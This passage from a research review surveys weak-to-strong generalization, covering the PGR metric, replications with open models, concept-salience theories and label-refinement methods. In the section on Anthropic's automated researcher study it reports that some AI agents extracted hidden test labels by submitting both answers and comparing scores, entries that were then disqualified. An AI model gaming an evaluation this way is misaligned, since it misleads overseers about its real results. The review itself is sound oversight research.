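# When Weak-to-Strong Generalization Succeeds: Concept Salience, Data Overlap and Error Structure

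## What weak-to-strong training is, and how much its results vary

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on labels from a less capable model and becomes more accurate than that model. The less capable model is the *weak supervisor* and the more capable one the *strong student*. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "correct" or "incorrect" beside a proposed answer to a science question. In many experiments, the student learns only some of the supervisor's mistakes, even though it isn't told which labels are wrong. How much more accurate the student becomes than its supervisor varies enormously from one dataset to the next.

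In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named the phenomenon and introduced the standard experiment for studying it. Developers steer chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. The group worried that a model more capable than its human raters might routinely produce outputs that nobody can judge reliably, such as a million lines of complicated code. They proposed studying the problem by analogy, with a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the future system. Because the researchers have the true answers, they can measure how well the large model does, which nobody could do in the situation the experiment imitates.

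### The training procedure

Both models start out *pretrained*, meaning they have learned to predict text from a very large body of it but have not been trained on the task at hand. A pretrained model encodes each input as a *representation*, a long list of numbers produced by its internal units. There are two common ways to adapt such a model to a task. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on labelled examples and adjusts the model's parameters, which also changes its representations. A *linear probe* leaves the model unchanged and fits a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation with a threshold. The probe can use only what the representation already lays out in a simple form, and it usually does worse than fine-tuning. In experiments by Burns and colleagues on a selection of language tasks with true labels, linear probes averaged 72 percent accuracy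 and fine-tuned models 82 percent.

Most of the language experiments use yes-or-no judgements. For SciQ, a collection of multiple-choice science questions, Burns and colleagues pair each question with one candidate answer at a time and have the model predict whether that answer is correct. They balance the two classes, so random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

1. Split the training data in half, keeping together any items that share a question or a premise. Fine-tune the small model on the first half with true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
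2. Run the supervisor on the second half and record its predictions. These are the *weak labels*. On the language tasks they are probabilities (0.8 for "correct", say) and not bare verdicts.
3. Fine-tune the large model on the second half with the weak labels. This is the strong student, and in fine-tuning it never sees a true label.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model with true labels. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*.
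5. Score all three models against the true answers on a separate test set.

The supervisor in step 1 was trained on correct labels, so its errors come from its own limits rather than from incorrect training data. A small model tends to get particular kinds of question wrong, and the student could in principle learn that pattern, whereas random errors would be spread evenly over the data and largely cancel out.

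Training pushes the student to match the weak labels, but a student that matched them on every possible input would be exactly as accurate as its supervisor. The student can do better only if it disagrees with some of the weak labels and is right more often than the supervisor when it does.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

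If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student scores the same as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that training on weak labels worked as well as training on true ones. PGR is negative when the student scores below the supervisor and exceeds 1 when the student scores above the ceiling.

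Dividing by the gap lets researchers compare tasks of different difficulty, but when the gap is small, small changes in accuracy produce large changes in PGR. If the supervisor scores 88 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, a student at 89 percent has a PGR of 0.5, and a student at 89.5 percent has a PGR of 0.75. On a test set of a thousand questions, those two students differ by five correct answers. With the 20-point gap of the first example, five answers would change PGR by only 0.025.

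Some published results have this problem. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) evaluates models on 500 mathematics problems, so each is worth 0.2 points of accuracy. Its weak model scored 11.4 percent and its ceiling 19.6, so a single problem shifts PGR by about 0.024, and a dozen lucky answers would shift it by nearly 0.3. A check on a test set ten times as large gave similar accuracies and a slightly lower PGR, which is reassuring for that pair of models but not for pairs with closer accuracies. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), PGR on SciQ passes 1 when GPT-2-medium supervises GPT-2-large, which the paper interprets as a sign that a student can outdo its ceiling. That may be right, but the models are neighbouring sizes of one old family, and a small denominator seems at least as likely an explanation.

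The usual ceiling, a large model trained on true labels, may be too low, because that model still makes mistakes on some examples that the supervisor gets right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports averages over 180 training runs, covering 12 pairs of open models on 15 datasets each. The supervisors averaged 79.2 percent, the students 82.5 and the usual ceiling 86.3, which gives a PGR of about 0.46 on the averages. The paper also estimates a higher ceiling of 89.2 percent by adding what only the supervisor can contribute. With that ceiling, the same students' PGR falls to 0.33.

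PGR and accuracy can also rank two students in opposite orders. In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised linear probes on two much better vision models from the DINO family. AlexNet scored 56.6 percent. The smaller student reached 60.7 against a ceiling of 63.7, for a PGR of 0.58, while the larger one reached 64.2 against a ceiling of 74.9, for a PGR of 0.42. The larger student gained nearly twice as many points but recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet and its own ceiling. PGR measures how much of the student's potential the weak labels brought out, so a reader who wants to know how well the student performs has to look at its accuracy.

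### Results for GPT-4-family models in 2023

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used pretrained models that share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, ranging from very small models to GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested three kinds of task, and the results differed greatly between them.

On 22 language datasets, covering areas such as ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and reading comprehension, students almost always beat their supervisors. Even with a very weak supervisor and a far larger student, PGR stayed above 0.2, and for the largest students it was often above 0.5. It rose with both supervisor size and student size.

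The chess task is to find the best first move in a puzzle position. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were close in size. With a given supervisor, larger students recovered *less* of the gap. In some cases, a student with a much weaker supervisor played worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR does not measure this loss because it compares the student with the supervisor, not with the same model before fine-tuning.

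For the third task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies a human rater had preferred, on data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A reward model scores replies in place of human raters during reinforcement learning. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never passed 0.2, even when the teacher and student were fairly close in size. Using larger students did not raise it.

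If PGR rises with student size, as on the language tasks, stronger models will make up for more of a weak supervisor's shortcomings, but if it falls, as on chess, a fixed supervisor becomes less adequate as models improve. Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, gave the poorest result, and Burns and colleagues concluded from this that plain reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale badly to superhuman models. They found that an extra loss term favouring confident predictions helped on most language tasks, a chain of intermediate-sized models helped on chess, and unsupervised fine-tuning on the conversations helped with reward modelling, but no remedy worked in all three settings.

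The language figures are medians, and results vary widely between datasets. Burns and colleagues published a plot for every dataset but replaced the datasets' names with numbers for confidentiality, so readers can't tell which task produced which result. They listed the contrast between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

### Replications with open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the language experiments with a single pair of models. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, which has sixteen times as many parameters. The group used the same datasets with a few additions, for a total of 25. It scored models by the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy. This area is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. On four datasets the supervisor,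 student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on all of the other 21.

The size of the effect varied strongly from dataset to dataset. Since the two models and the basic recipe stayed the same, most of that variation has to come from the datasets, or from how each dataset suits this pair of models. Some of it will come from the small-denominator problem. EleutherAI also tried changing the recipe, including by retraining on the student's own improved labels, using several alternative losses and filtering out suspect labels, but no change raised PGR consistently.

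Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, used the same two models on 19 datasets, with linear probes in place of fine-tuning. When they changed the mix of examples the student trained on, its results ranged from worse than the supervisor's to nearly as good as the ceiling. This is fairly direct evidence that the composition of the data matters, however that composition is best described.

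The almost unbroken record of success is partly due to selection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports results for 12 model pairs, after excluding three weaker supervisors because weak labels had made the student less accurate than it was at the start on some tasks. It also excludes the HellaSwag dataset, on which both supervisors and students often scored below 60 percent. These exclusions are sensible in a study of what predicts the size of the gain, but they remove the cases that matter most for estimating how often weak supervision fails.

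Failures also become common when the supervisor labels material unlike its own training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs degraded by noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. The student did worse than its supervisor in 11 of 19 corruption cases. A person judging the work of a system far more capable than any before it would be in a similar position. The standard experiment, in which supervisor and student see the same kind of data, may well therefore overstate how well the method works.

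In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a recent Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base on three tasks: predicting which chat reply people prefer, checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking code. They chose this pair partly because the large gap between the models keeps PGR stable. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task and reached a best PGR of 0.23. This is close to the 2023 result for reward modelling, although the models, data and methods were all different.

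They then set nine AI agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, to work on the same problem. After five days and 800 cumulative hours, the agents had developed a method with a PGR of 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the same method reached 0.94 when applied to mathematics and 0.47 when applied to code. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

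So a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels can exceed a PGR of 0.2, at least for this pair of models. But the agents had help that no supervisor of a superhuman system would have. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a PGR score computed from the true answers. Some agents extracted test labels by submitting both possible answers to a question and checking which scored higher. Anthropic disqualified the entries that relied on cheating, but true labels guided every step of the search that produced the rest. EleutherAI had concluded from its own uneven results that even when a student generalizes in the right direction, someone has to verify that it did, using a signal more reliable than the weak supervisor.

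### Three accounts of the variation

Without such a signal, one would need to know in advance which tasks will go well. Researchers have offered three kinds of explanation for why the same procedure recovers most of the gap on one dataset, recovers a tenth of it on another, and leaves the strong model worse than its weak supervisor on a third.

Burns and colleagues favoured an explanation based on *concept salience*. On this account, the student gains most when pretraining has already given it an accessible representation of the intended concept, so that even faulty labels are enough to bring it out.

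Shin and colleagues propose that the gain depends on *data overlap*, the number of training examples that contain both an easy pattern the supervisor can use and a hard pattern only the student can use. In their account, the supervisor labels these examples reliably, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them.

According to the *error structure* explanation, the student outperforms its supervisor where the supervisor makes kinds of mistakes that the student does not reproduce. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an early theory of this sort, in which weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the strong model cannot fit the weak model's errors.

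## Concept salience: does the strong model already represent the task?

A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned something about whether code does what the user asked for. Burns and colleagues base their explanation of weak-to-strong generalization on inferences like this one. On their view, the weak labels only need to indicate which of the strong model's many concepts is wanted, rather than teach it the task.

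Suppose a weak supervisor labels answers to science questions and tends to accept any answer that repeats words from the question. Its labels agree with "this answer is correct" on 75 percent of the examples and with "this answer is short" on barely more than half. If the student's representations already separate correct answers from incorrect ones, it can learn to predict correctness, and it will then reject many of the wrong answers the supervisor accepted. Without that concept, the student has to learn a rule from the labels alone, and that rule will probably include the supervisor's bias toward repeated words.

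### Why the truth can beat a better fit

The trouble with this story is that correctness is not the best match for the labels. The supervisor's own rule, repeated words and all, fits them perfectly. EleutherAI answers with a Bayesian reading of the training, in which a concept's prior plausibility counts as well as its fit:

odds after training = odds before training × (fit of the true concept / fit of the supervisor's rule)

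These are the odds of the true concept against the supervisor's rule. The labels favour the supervisor's rule, so the last factor is below 1. But if pretraining has given the student a strong enough prior for the true concept, that concept is still more probable.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the prior must favour the truth. Suppose a supervisor gives plain yes-or-no labels and is right 80 percent of the time. If the labels are the truth with 20 percent random error, each one carries about 0.72 bits of surprise on average. If they are the output of the supervisor's rule, each one carries none. After 1,000 labels, the evidence therefore favours the supervisor's rule by about 720 bits, a factor of 2^720. The prior can still outweigh this if it is thought of as a description length, so that a concept has a high prior when it takes few bits to specify in terms of what the model already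 represents. Specifying a concept the student already has might take a few bits, while specifying exactly which mistakes a model with half a billion parameters makes could easily take thousands.

Fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian inference, and EleutherAI offers the Bayesian reading as an analogy with regularization, which penalizes a model for moving towards complicated or unlikely solutions. The analogy still makes clear that salience is comparative, a matter of how much more readily the student arrives at the intended concept than at the supervisor's rule. It also suggests that this advantage fades with more labels, because each one adds evidence for the supervisor's rule while the prior stays the same. Burns and colleagues likewise expect that a student with unlimited weak labels would copy its supervisor perfectly.

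### Three measures of salience

Burns and colleagues left the definition of salience as an open question, but they tried two ways of measuring it and hinted at another.

The simplest test is to prompt the model. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, for instance by telling the model to respond with 1 if the answer to a science question is correct and with 0 otherwise. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of labelled examples. If the model does well, the concept was plainly accessible, but failure is harder to interpret. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) tested pretrained Llama models on three benchmarks and found that zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing, even with a highly optimized prompt. The same models did well after fine-tuning on labels they had generated themselves.

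The accuracy of a linear probe trained on true labels measures *linear salience*. Burns and colleagues measured it at the model's final layer. A model may score low and still encode the concept, either in a form that no weighted sum can pick out or more clearly at an earlier layer.

A concept is also salient if training has to change the model very little in order to bring it out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give this idea a precise form:

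excess description length = (sum of the losses on each training label, just before the model trains on it) − (number of labels × final loss on test data)

The sum is the number of bits it would take to send the training labels to someone who has an identical copy of the model and updates it after each label. The second term is the number of bits it would take to send the same number of fresh labels using the finished model. The difference measures how much generalizable information training has put into the model. For example, two models might start out guessing on a yes-or-no task, at 1 bit per label, and end at 0.3 bits per label after 1,000 examples. If one reaches 0.3 bits within the first ten examples, its excess description length is at most 7 bits. If the other improves steadily throughout, its excess description length is about 350 bits. Their accuracies before and after training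 could be identical, but the first model evidently needed very little information from training.

*Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to language models, reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the capability is already latent. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts parameters instead of bits, and finds that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a trained one. As Donoway and colleagues point out, a latent capability and an absent one can produce the same zero-shot score, so these measures may detect a concept that prompting misses.

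### How weak training changes the representation

Burns and colleagues test salience most directly by comparing five ways of training the same strong model, with results averaged over a selection of their language tasks.

| Fine-tuning of the whole model | Linear probe fitted afterwards | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | On weak labels | Below 72% |
| None | On true labels | 72% |
| On weak labels | None | Below 78% |
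| On weak labels | On true labels | 78% |
| On true labels | None | 82% |

With true labels, a linear probe on the pretrained model's final layer scored ten points lower than fine-tuning, so that layer did not already represent the concepts in a fully linear form. Fine-tuning on weak labels and then fitting the same kind of probe recovered six of those ten points, although the fine-tuning itself used no true labels.

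On average, a linear probe on the pretrained strong model reached 72 percent accuracy, about two-thirds of the way from guessing (50 percent) to fine-tuning on true labels (82 percent). After the model was trained on weak labels, the probe reached 78 percent. Much of each concept was therefore readable before weak training, and training on flawed labels made it more so. This partly supports the common summary of weak-to-strong generalization, that the strong model already knows the task and the weak labels merely bring that knowledge out.

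We can't tell from the accuracies whether the extra six points come from eliciting or teaching. The pretrained model may have encoded the rest of the concept in a nonlinear form, which fine-tuning then rearranged, or the student may have learned something new about the task. None of the five conditions fine-tunes a model on the same questions with uninformative labels, which would help because some of the improvement may come from exposure to the material alone.

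A probe trained on true labels could reach 78 percent accuracy from the student's representation, noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers. Weak training had therefore improved the representation more than those answers showed. Burns and colleagues compare this with earlier work on misleading cues, in which models trained on biased labels gave biased answers but still represented the right concept well. They suggest first using weak labels to make a concept more linear, then extracting it with simpler methods. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also reports that weak-to-strong training makes the true concepts easier to separate linearly.

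These figures are averages, so they don't show which datasets weak training works well on. A task where the base probe scores 60 percent might gain as much from weak training as one where it scores 85 percent.

### When the labels can teach very little

If a model performs well with only five labelled examples in its prompt, it must be using something it has already learned, because five examples can hardly teach it to judge science answers or ethical excuses. Burns and colleagues tried five-shot prompting with true labels on seven language tasks. Most model sizes did poorly, but for the largest models it became competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

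They then put weak labels in the prompt. Accuracy was lower than with true labels and rose with the supervisor's quality. For the largest students, five weak labels in a prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on the full set of weak labels, and sometimes better. Fine-tuning with the extra loss term for confident predictions still generally did best. These results suggest that very large models seem to need very little supervision to select the right concept on familiar tasks.

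However, questions much like those in SciQ probably appeared in the models' pretraining text, perhaps with answers. Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage* and suspect that it inflates prompting results more than fine-tuning results. A superhuman model's most important abilities may not be demonstrated anywhere in its pretraining data, which could make them harder to elicit.

In the image experiment with AlexNet and the DINO models, the DINO models had learned from images without class labels, so nobody had shown them the task of sorting pictures into categories. Yet linear probes on the two models, trained on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, recovered 58 and 42 percent of the gap. The representations stayed fixed during this training, so the whole gain has to come from structure that was already there. This is probably the cleanest evidence for the salience account, at least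 for images.

In this design, the strong ceiling is the accuracy of a true-label probe on the pretrained model, which is the definition of linear salience. The larger DINO model had higher linear salience and produced a more accurate student, but its PGR was lower. Salience might therefore predict how accurate a student becomes without predicting how much of the gap it recovers, though two models are limited evidence.

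Wen and colleagues removed the supervisor altogether. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a pretrained model label a dataset by itself. It starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises labels one at a time. It favours sets of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it rules out contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to one mathematics problem as correct. The same model then trains on the final labels.

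On a test of common misconceptions, the algorithm reached 90.9 percent accuracy, compared with 92.0 percent for training on true labels. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems, it reached 77.0 percent, compared with 78.1. It was also tested on a task that people are poor at, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right about 60 percent of the time, while the algorithm reached about 80 percent, the same as training on true labels.

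For tasks like these, a short description and a demand for coherence were enough to find the concept. Wen and colleagues also tested whether any equally accurate labels would have worked as well. They took correct labels, flipped some at random until the accuracy matched that of the model's own labels, and put each set into a long prompt. The model's own labels worked better every time. The researchers suspect that the model's errors fit its existing understanding of the task, whereas random errors conflict with it.

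### Trying to make a concept more salient

If low salience causes poor results, raising it should improve them. Burns and colleagues tested this on reward modelling, where PGR had been about 0.1. They suspected that pretrained models do not naturally represent which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. So before the weak-to-strong step, they trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations in the dataset, both good and bad, without showing it the human ratings.

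The extra training raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percent. This presumably means percentage points, since it and stopping training at the best moment, which added about 5 points, together made reward modelling competitive with the language and chess tasks. The extra training also improved models trained on true ratings, so Burns and colleagues compared the student with a ceiling that had received the same extra training. The gain therefore doesn't come only from making the strong model better in general.

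Unlike most of the evidence, the experiment changed something before weak training and got a better result. The group inferred that the extra training would make preferences more salient, but the student may, for example, have just become used to the format of the conversations. Fitting a probe for human preferences before and after the extra training would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

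Wen and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that preferences are hard for pretrained models to represent. One of their benchmarks, Alpaca, asks which of two assistant replies is more helpful and harmless. Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.0 percent when trained on its own labels and 65.5 percent when trained on labels from individual human annotators. By this measure, the concept was salient enough to do without human labels. Yet zero-shot prompting was close to chance, and a linear probe trained without labels reached only 53 percent. Whether human preferences count as a salient concept seems to depend on the method used to find it. It may also depend on the data, since the test answers in Alpaca are majority votes of four people, and a majority view is probably easier to predict than individual ratings.

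If the student's representations are a better guide than the weak labels, giving them more influence should help. To test this, EleutherAI used the weak labels to fit two kinds of probe to the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. One was an ordinary linear probe. The other judged each example by the weak labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar representations, so that neighbours would tend to outvote isolated errors.

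They used these probes in three ways:

- as classifiers in their own right, in place of a fine-tuned student;
- as filters, to discard the 10 percent of examples on which probe and weak label disagreed most;
- as a source of new labels, on which they then fine-tuned the student.

All three did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. On some datasets a probe beat the fine-tuned student, but on others PGR was so low that the group cut the points off its graph. Averaging over more neighbours, which pushes the result further towards whatever the representation makes prominent, gradually improved results on a few datasets but steadily worsened them on most.

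Retraining the student on its own predictions did not consistently improve it either. EleutherAI saw a risk that repeating this step indefinitely would make the student converge on whichever concept is most salient to it, even if that concept is unrelated to the task.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That could be right for datasets where the student nearly reaches its ceiling. On the others, the same model did better with true labels, so either ordinary training left some knowledge unelicited or the true labels taught the model something. The 72, 78 and 82 percent figures suggest another reason for the failures, which is that the pretrained representation is only a partial guide to the concept. Fine-tuning can improve that representation, but a probe has to use it as it is. EleutherAI's results are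 evidence against the idea that a salient concept is already fully formed in the model and only has to be read off. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that pretraining makes some concepts easier to learn than others.

### When another concept is more salient

A salient concept helps only if it is the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets that contain other salient concepts besides truth. One consists of political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political stance, which are uncorrelated in the dataset. The paper tests methods that use either no labels or labels from a much easier task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger.

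Every method's predictions followed political stance when the prompt asked for it, and nearly every method's predictions still followed political stance more closely than factual correctness when the prompt asked for correctness. In another test, Canavan and colleagues added irrelevant features to solutions of mathematics problems. A remark that some character agreed with one of the solutions lowered accuracy by more than ten points for most methods. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered it by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than two.

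Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, which might work better than the unsupervised methods. A weak supervisor that judges facts even moderately well produces labels that agree with factual correctness more often than with political stance, which is the information those methods lacked. Weak supervision would not help if the supervisor were politically biased, because its errors would follow political stance, the salient wrong concept.

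### The charge of circularity

Because agreement with a character did more damage than punctuation or tense, Canavan and colleagues conclude that it is more salient to the model. It would be circular to then explain the damage by the salience. The same objection applies to Burns and colleagues' suggestion about reward modelling. If the only evidence that a concept is salient is that weak training brings it out, then "weak training works when the concept is salient" is true by definition and can't be used to predict when weak training will work.

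The solution is to establish salience in advance. Wen and colleagues tried to do this by choosing a concept that should *not* be salient. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, defined that one as the better poem, and used their algorithm to have Llama 70B label the pairs. As they had predicted, the labels were no more accurate than guessing.

This was a genuine prediction, but the poem test shows a limit of learning without labels and is little evidence about weak-to-strong training. A language model surely represents whether a poem contains the word "sun", and a linear probe would probably detect it easily. But the algorithm receives no labels from outside, so it could not determine that "better" meant "mentions the sun". Even a poor supervisor's labels would supply that information, and a student might well learn the rule quickly. A model may represent a concept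 clearly without connecting it to the description of the task, and weak labels are supposed to provide that connection.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the right kind of test in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, which are copies of the models saved at intervals during pretraining. At each checkpoint they measured the accuracy of a true-label probe on the final layer and the model's accuracy after training on weak labels from a smaller model. They used two preference datasets, CAI-Harmless for harmlessness and HH-RLHF for helpfulness.

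The earliest checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors. As pretraining continued, student accuracy and probe accuracy both rose and then levelled off. Over the first 50 checkpoints, Yao and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in student accuracy (R²) explained separately by probe accuracy and by the usual pretraining measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Model and dataset | R² with probe accuracy | R² with text-prediction loss |
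|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

In three of the four cases, linear salience was clearly the better predictor, which is evidence that it captures something more specific than general progress in pretraining. But almost everything about a model improves early in pretraining, so two measurements taken over that period will tend to rise together whether or not one depends on the other. Yao and colleagues describe the students in their main text as a linear layer on top of a frozen model, although their appendix mentions fine-tuning. If the model stayed frozen, the student was itself a linear probe. In that case, the study compared a probe trained on weak labels with one trained on true labels, and we would expect their results to be correlated.

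The study also doesn't explain why weak-to-strong generalization works better on some datasets than on others. Its correlations are across checkpoints within a dataset, and they are with accuracy rather than PGR. The ceiling presumably also rises during pretraining, so a student can become more accurate without recovering more of the gap, as the larger DINO model did. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) connects representations with student errors, but its measure depends on the choice of supervisor and on how the two models' representations relate, not on whether the student already has the concept.

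No published study appears to have measured salience before weak training and compared it with PGR across a range of datasets. EleutherAI's 21 informative datasets would be a natural place to start, since the pair of models is the same throughout. Researchers could probe and prompt Llama 3 8B on each task before training it on the weak labels. Tasks with high probe accuracy will usually have high ceilings too, and PGR is calculated from the ceiling, so probe accuracy and PGR could be correlated simply because of the formula. The analysis would also have to account for the supervisor's accuracy on each dataset. Because the probe needs true labels, it can measure linear salience only on tasks where somebody can already check the answers.

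## Theories in which pretraining supplies the concept and weak labels select it

The salience account does not specify how a model represents a concept or how many weak labels are needed to select one. Several groups have made the account precise by replacing the language model with a mathematical object simple enough to prove theorems about.

### Choosing among concepts the model already has

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretrained language model as a mixture of *latent concepts*, which are different ways of responding to the same input, such as answering like a polite assistant or talking like a pirate. The model behaves as if it inferred from the prompt which concept applies and responded accordingly. Ideally, weak training would change how often the model uses each concept without changing the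 concepts themselves.

When researchers told Falcon-7B, a small model, to talk like a pirate and asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it replied in the right style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. A good student model would learn the style from labels like this one and rely on its own pretraining for the film history.

In the mathematical version, each concept k is a direction β_k in a space of d dimensions, and the response to an input x is the weighted sum β_k·x plus some noise. The directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The pretrained strong model uses concept k with probability α_k. The goal is a model that always uses one particular concept, β\*, and the weak supervisor always uses a distorted copy of it, β_w. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, with some pull back towards the original model, produces on average

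student = (1 − u) × β_w + u × (α₁β₁ + α₂β₂ + …)

where u runs from 0 (copy the supervisor) to 1 (keep the original model). Neither ingredient is correct, and Somerstep and colleagues prove that blending them leaves an error that no number of extra labels removes.

Even in this theory, plain fine-tuning can beat both the supervisor and the original model, though it can't come close to β\*. Suppose there are five equally likely concepts, and β_w has length 1, an overlap (β\*·β_w) of 0.8 with the intended direction and none with the other four. The squared distance from β\* is then 0.40 for the supervisor and 0.80 for the original model. The best blend, with u at about 0.27, has a squared distance of 0.33.

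The alternative is to refine the labels before training on them:

1. Put several questions, with the weak supervisor's answers, into the prompt of the untouched strong model.
2. Add a new question and record the strong model's answer as the refined label.
3. Repeat this for the remaining training questions.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on the refined labels.

With other pirate answers in its prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the Billy the Kid question as a pirate and named Paul Newman. The examples had indicated the concept, and the strong model had supplied the content. The guarantee for this procedure, up to a constant factor, is

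expected error ≤ dσ²/n + Σ (α_k / α\*) × e^(−mρ)

where the sum runs over the wrong concepts, α\* is the original probability of the right one, n is the number of refined labels, m is the number of examples in each prompt and σ² is the noise in the strong model's answers. The first term is the usual error from estimating d numbers with n noisy labels. The second reflects the chance that the strong model infers the wrong concept, which shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer. For a supervisor with a systematic bias, ρ = (β\*·β_w)² / 36σ², so if the overlap halves, the prompt needs four times as many examples.

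The theorem assumes that the original mixture contains the intended concept and that β_w is perpendicular to every wrong concept. The second assumption means that the supervisor can make mistakes, but they never resemble a different concept. A politically biased supervisor would violate it, and if the bias were strong enough, a longer prompt would only increase the probability that the strong model assigns to the political concept.

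### Testing refinement against the untouched model

In the main experiment, four small models wrote answers in a pirate persona, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini were the students. GPT-4o graded the students' answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style. Plain fine-tuning taught the persona but pushed content scores well below those of the original strong model, and worse supervisors lowered them further. Refinement kept content scores close to the original model's.

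Somerstep and colleagues also compared refinement with two methods from Burns and colleagues. They could not change the training loss of OpenAI's models, so they imitated one of the methods, the confidence loss, by giving each question two answers, one from the supervisor and one from the strong model. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, averaged over the four supervisors.

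| Method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Chain of models, with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the middle | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Weak answers mixed with the strong model's own | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The last two rows fit the blending formula. The chain copies the supervisor closely, including its errors. Mixing in the strong model's answers preserves content but teaches less of the persona.

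The pirate task suits the theory unusually well because it separates style from accuracy by design. Mathematics is a harder test because the weak answers are supposed to improve accuracy itself. On two sets of mathematics problems, plain fine-tuning often made GPT-3.5 Turbo substantially worse, while refined labels improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined labels.

Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the untouched strong model, which is a stricter test than a positive PGR. Plain training sometimes passes this test. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student writes the answers and a small mathematics expert supplies the training signal. The student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 38.9 to 54.4, above the expert's 51.8. Its score on IFBench, a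 test of following instructions, fell from 26.3 to 25.9, a difference too small to mean much.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under broader assumptions, refinement also has an error floor. If the strong model has no information about how the supervisor distorts each concept, it will sometimes infer the wrong concept, and the refined labels will include responses from it. An idealized procedure avoids this by estimating the concepts in both models' outputs, matching them up, and combining the supervisor's choice of concept with the strong model's version of it. The researchers approximated this by sorting a strong model's answers into clusters and fine-tuning on the cluster closest to the weak labels. In a small persona test, the student learned the persona without losing accuracy, but the researchers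 doubt that the procedure is practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning.

### A known subspace and an unknown direction

In the mixture theory, the strong model already has the exact concept and only has to select it. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a strong model that has only approximate information about where the concept lies and still has to find it.

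Their setting is a reward model. A vector x of d numbers represents a prompt together with a reply, and the true reward is a sum over K tasks:

r\*(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

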